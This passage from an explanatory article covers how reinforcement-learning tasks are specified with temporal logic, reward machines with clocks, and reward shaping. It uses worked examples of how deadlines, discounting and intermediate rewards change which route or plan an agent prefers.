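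Designers also have to choose how far ahead to relabel. Ghosh and colleagues found that GCSL did worse when they used only goals up to three steps away. But *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) found that policies trained by imitation got worse at reaching nearby goals as their training goals became more distant, with a milder effect for reinforcement learning. Policies could still do well with some distant goals if the program drew most goals from nearer in the run, so distance alone did not explain the effect.

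### Writing the goal as a formula

Temporal logic is a formal language for describing how events unfold over time. In linear temporal logic, which dates from 1977, a formula is true or false of a complete run. Its operators include "eventually", "always" and "until", so a designer can write "eventually reach the goal" or "stay out of the lava until you reach the goal". A bounded operator adds a deadline. For example, "reach the goal within 10 steps" means that the agent is at the goal now or at some point in the next 10 steps.

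An agent that maximises the probability that its formula is true takes the long route if the formula is "eventually reach the goal" and the direct route if it is "reach the goal within 10 steps". The designer doesn't have to set a goal bonus or a failure penalty, but does have to choose the deadline.

A program that checks a formula during an unfinished run needs a third answer, "undecided", besides true and false. With a 10-step limit, the formula is true or false by step 10. Without a limit, it may stay undecided indefinitely while the agent can still reach the goal, which is why no fixed number of samples is enough to learn a goal without a time limit in every environment.

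Signal temporal logic applies the same operators to measured quantities and also gives each formula a margin. Suppose a delivery robot must come within 1 metre of a door in the next 10 seconds. If it gets as close as 0.4 metres, it satisfies the formula with a margin of 0.6. If it gets no closer than 3 metres, the margin is −2. The margin gives a learning agent more information than a plain true or false.

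### Reward machines with clocks

To train an agent on such tasks, researchers often turn the formula into a reward machine, a small automaton that changes state when certain events happen and can give a reward at each change. For example, a robot may have to fetch coffee and take it to a desk. The reward machine starts in a "no coffee" state, moves to "has coffee" when the robot visits the coffee machine, and gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the desk with the coffee. The agent observes the reward machine's state along with its own position, so the reward can depend on what it did earlier.

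An ordinary reward machine has no clock. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds resettable clocks and conditions on them. In one example, a taxi has to pick up a passenger by time 14 and gets more reward for driving slowly. The machine can give one-off rewards or apply a penalty for each unit of time. The agent chooses what to do next and how long to wait, and every action takes one unit of time.

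When the clocks count whole units, the agent can use Q-learning on states that combine its surroundings, the machine's state and the clock readings. The set of these states is finite because a clock can stop counting once it passes the largest number in any condition. After waiting d units and taking an action, the agent multiplies the estimated value of the next state by γ^(d+1), so waiting reduces the value of later rewards.

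With continuous time, there may be no optimal policy. In one example, the agent must wait for more than zero time, and shorter waits bring its return arbitrarily close to 11.3 without ever reaching it. Roy, Majumdar and colleagues therefore look for nearly optimal policies, using waits very close to whole numbers.

A method similar to hindsight relabelling also speeds up learning. After each real step, the program calculates the reward the machine would have given if the clocks had shown different times or the agent had waited for a different length of time, and the agent learns from these imagined steps too. In tests on a taxi grid and a frozen lake, the imagined steps raised returns significantly and helped the agent finish sooner. One taxi task had more than 23 million possible combinations of states and clock readings, but the agent visited only 2,990 of them, and training took 84 seconds.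 The original taxi and lake grids had only 500 and 64 states, so the tests are weak evidence about larger problems.

### Payments along the way

Another of their experiments compared a formal specification with a hand-designed reward. A taxi had to wait at least 12 time units before picking up a passenger, visit a green zone within the next 15, and reach the destination within 15 more. One machine gave a reward of 1 only if the taxi met all three conditions. The agent did not reliably learn the task from this reward, but it did when it received intermediate rewards for each condition.

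Roy, Majumdar and colleagues write that such rewards improve learning without changing the specification. The rewards can still change which policy is best, even though the specification stays the same. Suppose a courier must collect a parcel and then deliver it. Plan A always collects the parcel but delivers it only half the time. Plan B does both with probability 0.8 and otherwise does neither. If the machine gives a reward of 0.75 for collection and 0.25 for delivery, plan A averages 0.875 and plan B averages 0.8, so the agent chooses plan A, which delivers fewer parcels. Any reward for collection above 0.6 has this effect if the two rewards add up to 1. Potential-based shaping would avoid the problem.

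Two papers from 2026 give designers more ways to describe a task, but designers must still set the rewards. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026), a reward machine can change state when the margin of a formula crosses a threshold. A formula can also detect that the agent is stuck, so the program can end the run. Several machines can operate at once, and the agent's reward is a weighted sum of their rewards. The designer chooses the weights, which brings back the problem of tuning a bonus against a penalty.

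The standard reward for the grid world in the first case study already trades off success probability against completion time. Success after n steps earns 1 − 0.9 × n / N, where N is the time limit, and failure earns 0. With N = 100, the direct route averages 0.86 and the long route 0.82, while with N = 200 they average 0.88 and 0.91. A designer who raises the time limit from 100 to 200 therefore also changes which route the agent prefers.

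*A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schmeil, Waxenegger-Wilfing and Schirmer, 2026) starts from behaviour trees, which robotics engineers use to combine small tasks in sequence, in parallel or as fallbacks. In this paper, each small task is a temporal formula. Software converts the tree into a network that tracks progress and gives a reward for each completed part, following rules that the user can adjust. In one example, the reward is 0.75 for reaching a place and 0.25 for staying there, because the user considers arrival more important. Schmeil and colleagues report that these rewards let agents learn tasks on which ordinary reinforcement learning failed.

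Their method also lets an agent retry a task after violating its formula, but gives it a penalty. They show that the network can then output success for a run that violated the specification, such as one in which the agent briefly left a place where it was supposed to stay. An agent that misses a 10-step limit receives the penalty and gets another 10 steps, so the strict deadline becomes a penalty for lateness. The network's success output is guaranteed to be correct only when no formula fails during the run.

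### How discounting brings back haste

The specification "eventually reach the goal" contains no preference for speed. The usual translation gives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true. The training algorithm then discounts that reward, and this setting alone makes the agent prefer faster routes. Roy, Majumdar and colleagues used γ = 0.999 in their experiments. If the long route takes 200 steps, that discount makes the agent take the direct route, although it is less likely to reach the goal that way.

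A designer could discount only the steps on which the machine changes state. Each successful run then has one discounted step however long it takes, so the long route has the higher value. But delay again carries no penalty, so the agent may keep waiting and never set off.

Geometric temporal logic puts the discount into the formula instead. Each operator has a fixed probability of expiring at every step, and "eventually reach the goal" is true only if the agent arrives before the operator expires. If the expiry probability is 1 − γ, a run that reaches the goal after T steps satisfies the formula with probability γ^T. Discounted temporal logics have no random expiry and give the run a score of γ^T directly, rather than a value of true or false.

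Both approaches therefore rank the two routes the same way a discounted completion reward does. They keep the preference for haste but make it part of the specification, where people can see and debate it. An engineer who adjusts the training algorithm is then less likely to change that preference by accident. These logics also make learning guarantees possible, because events far in the future hardly affect the score.

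A designer can give each part of a formula its own discount rate, which a single training discount does not allow. With a discount γ, a run that first breaks an "always" rule at step t scores 1 − γ^t for that rule, so at γ = 0.99 a collision at step 500 lowers the score by less than 0.01. A delivery robot might therefore need a fast rate for "eventually deliver the parcel" and a much slower one for "never hit anyone".
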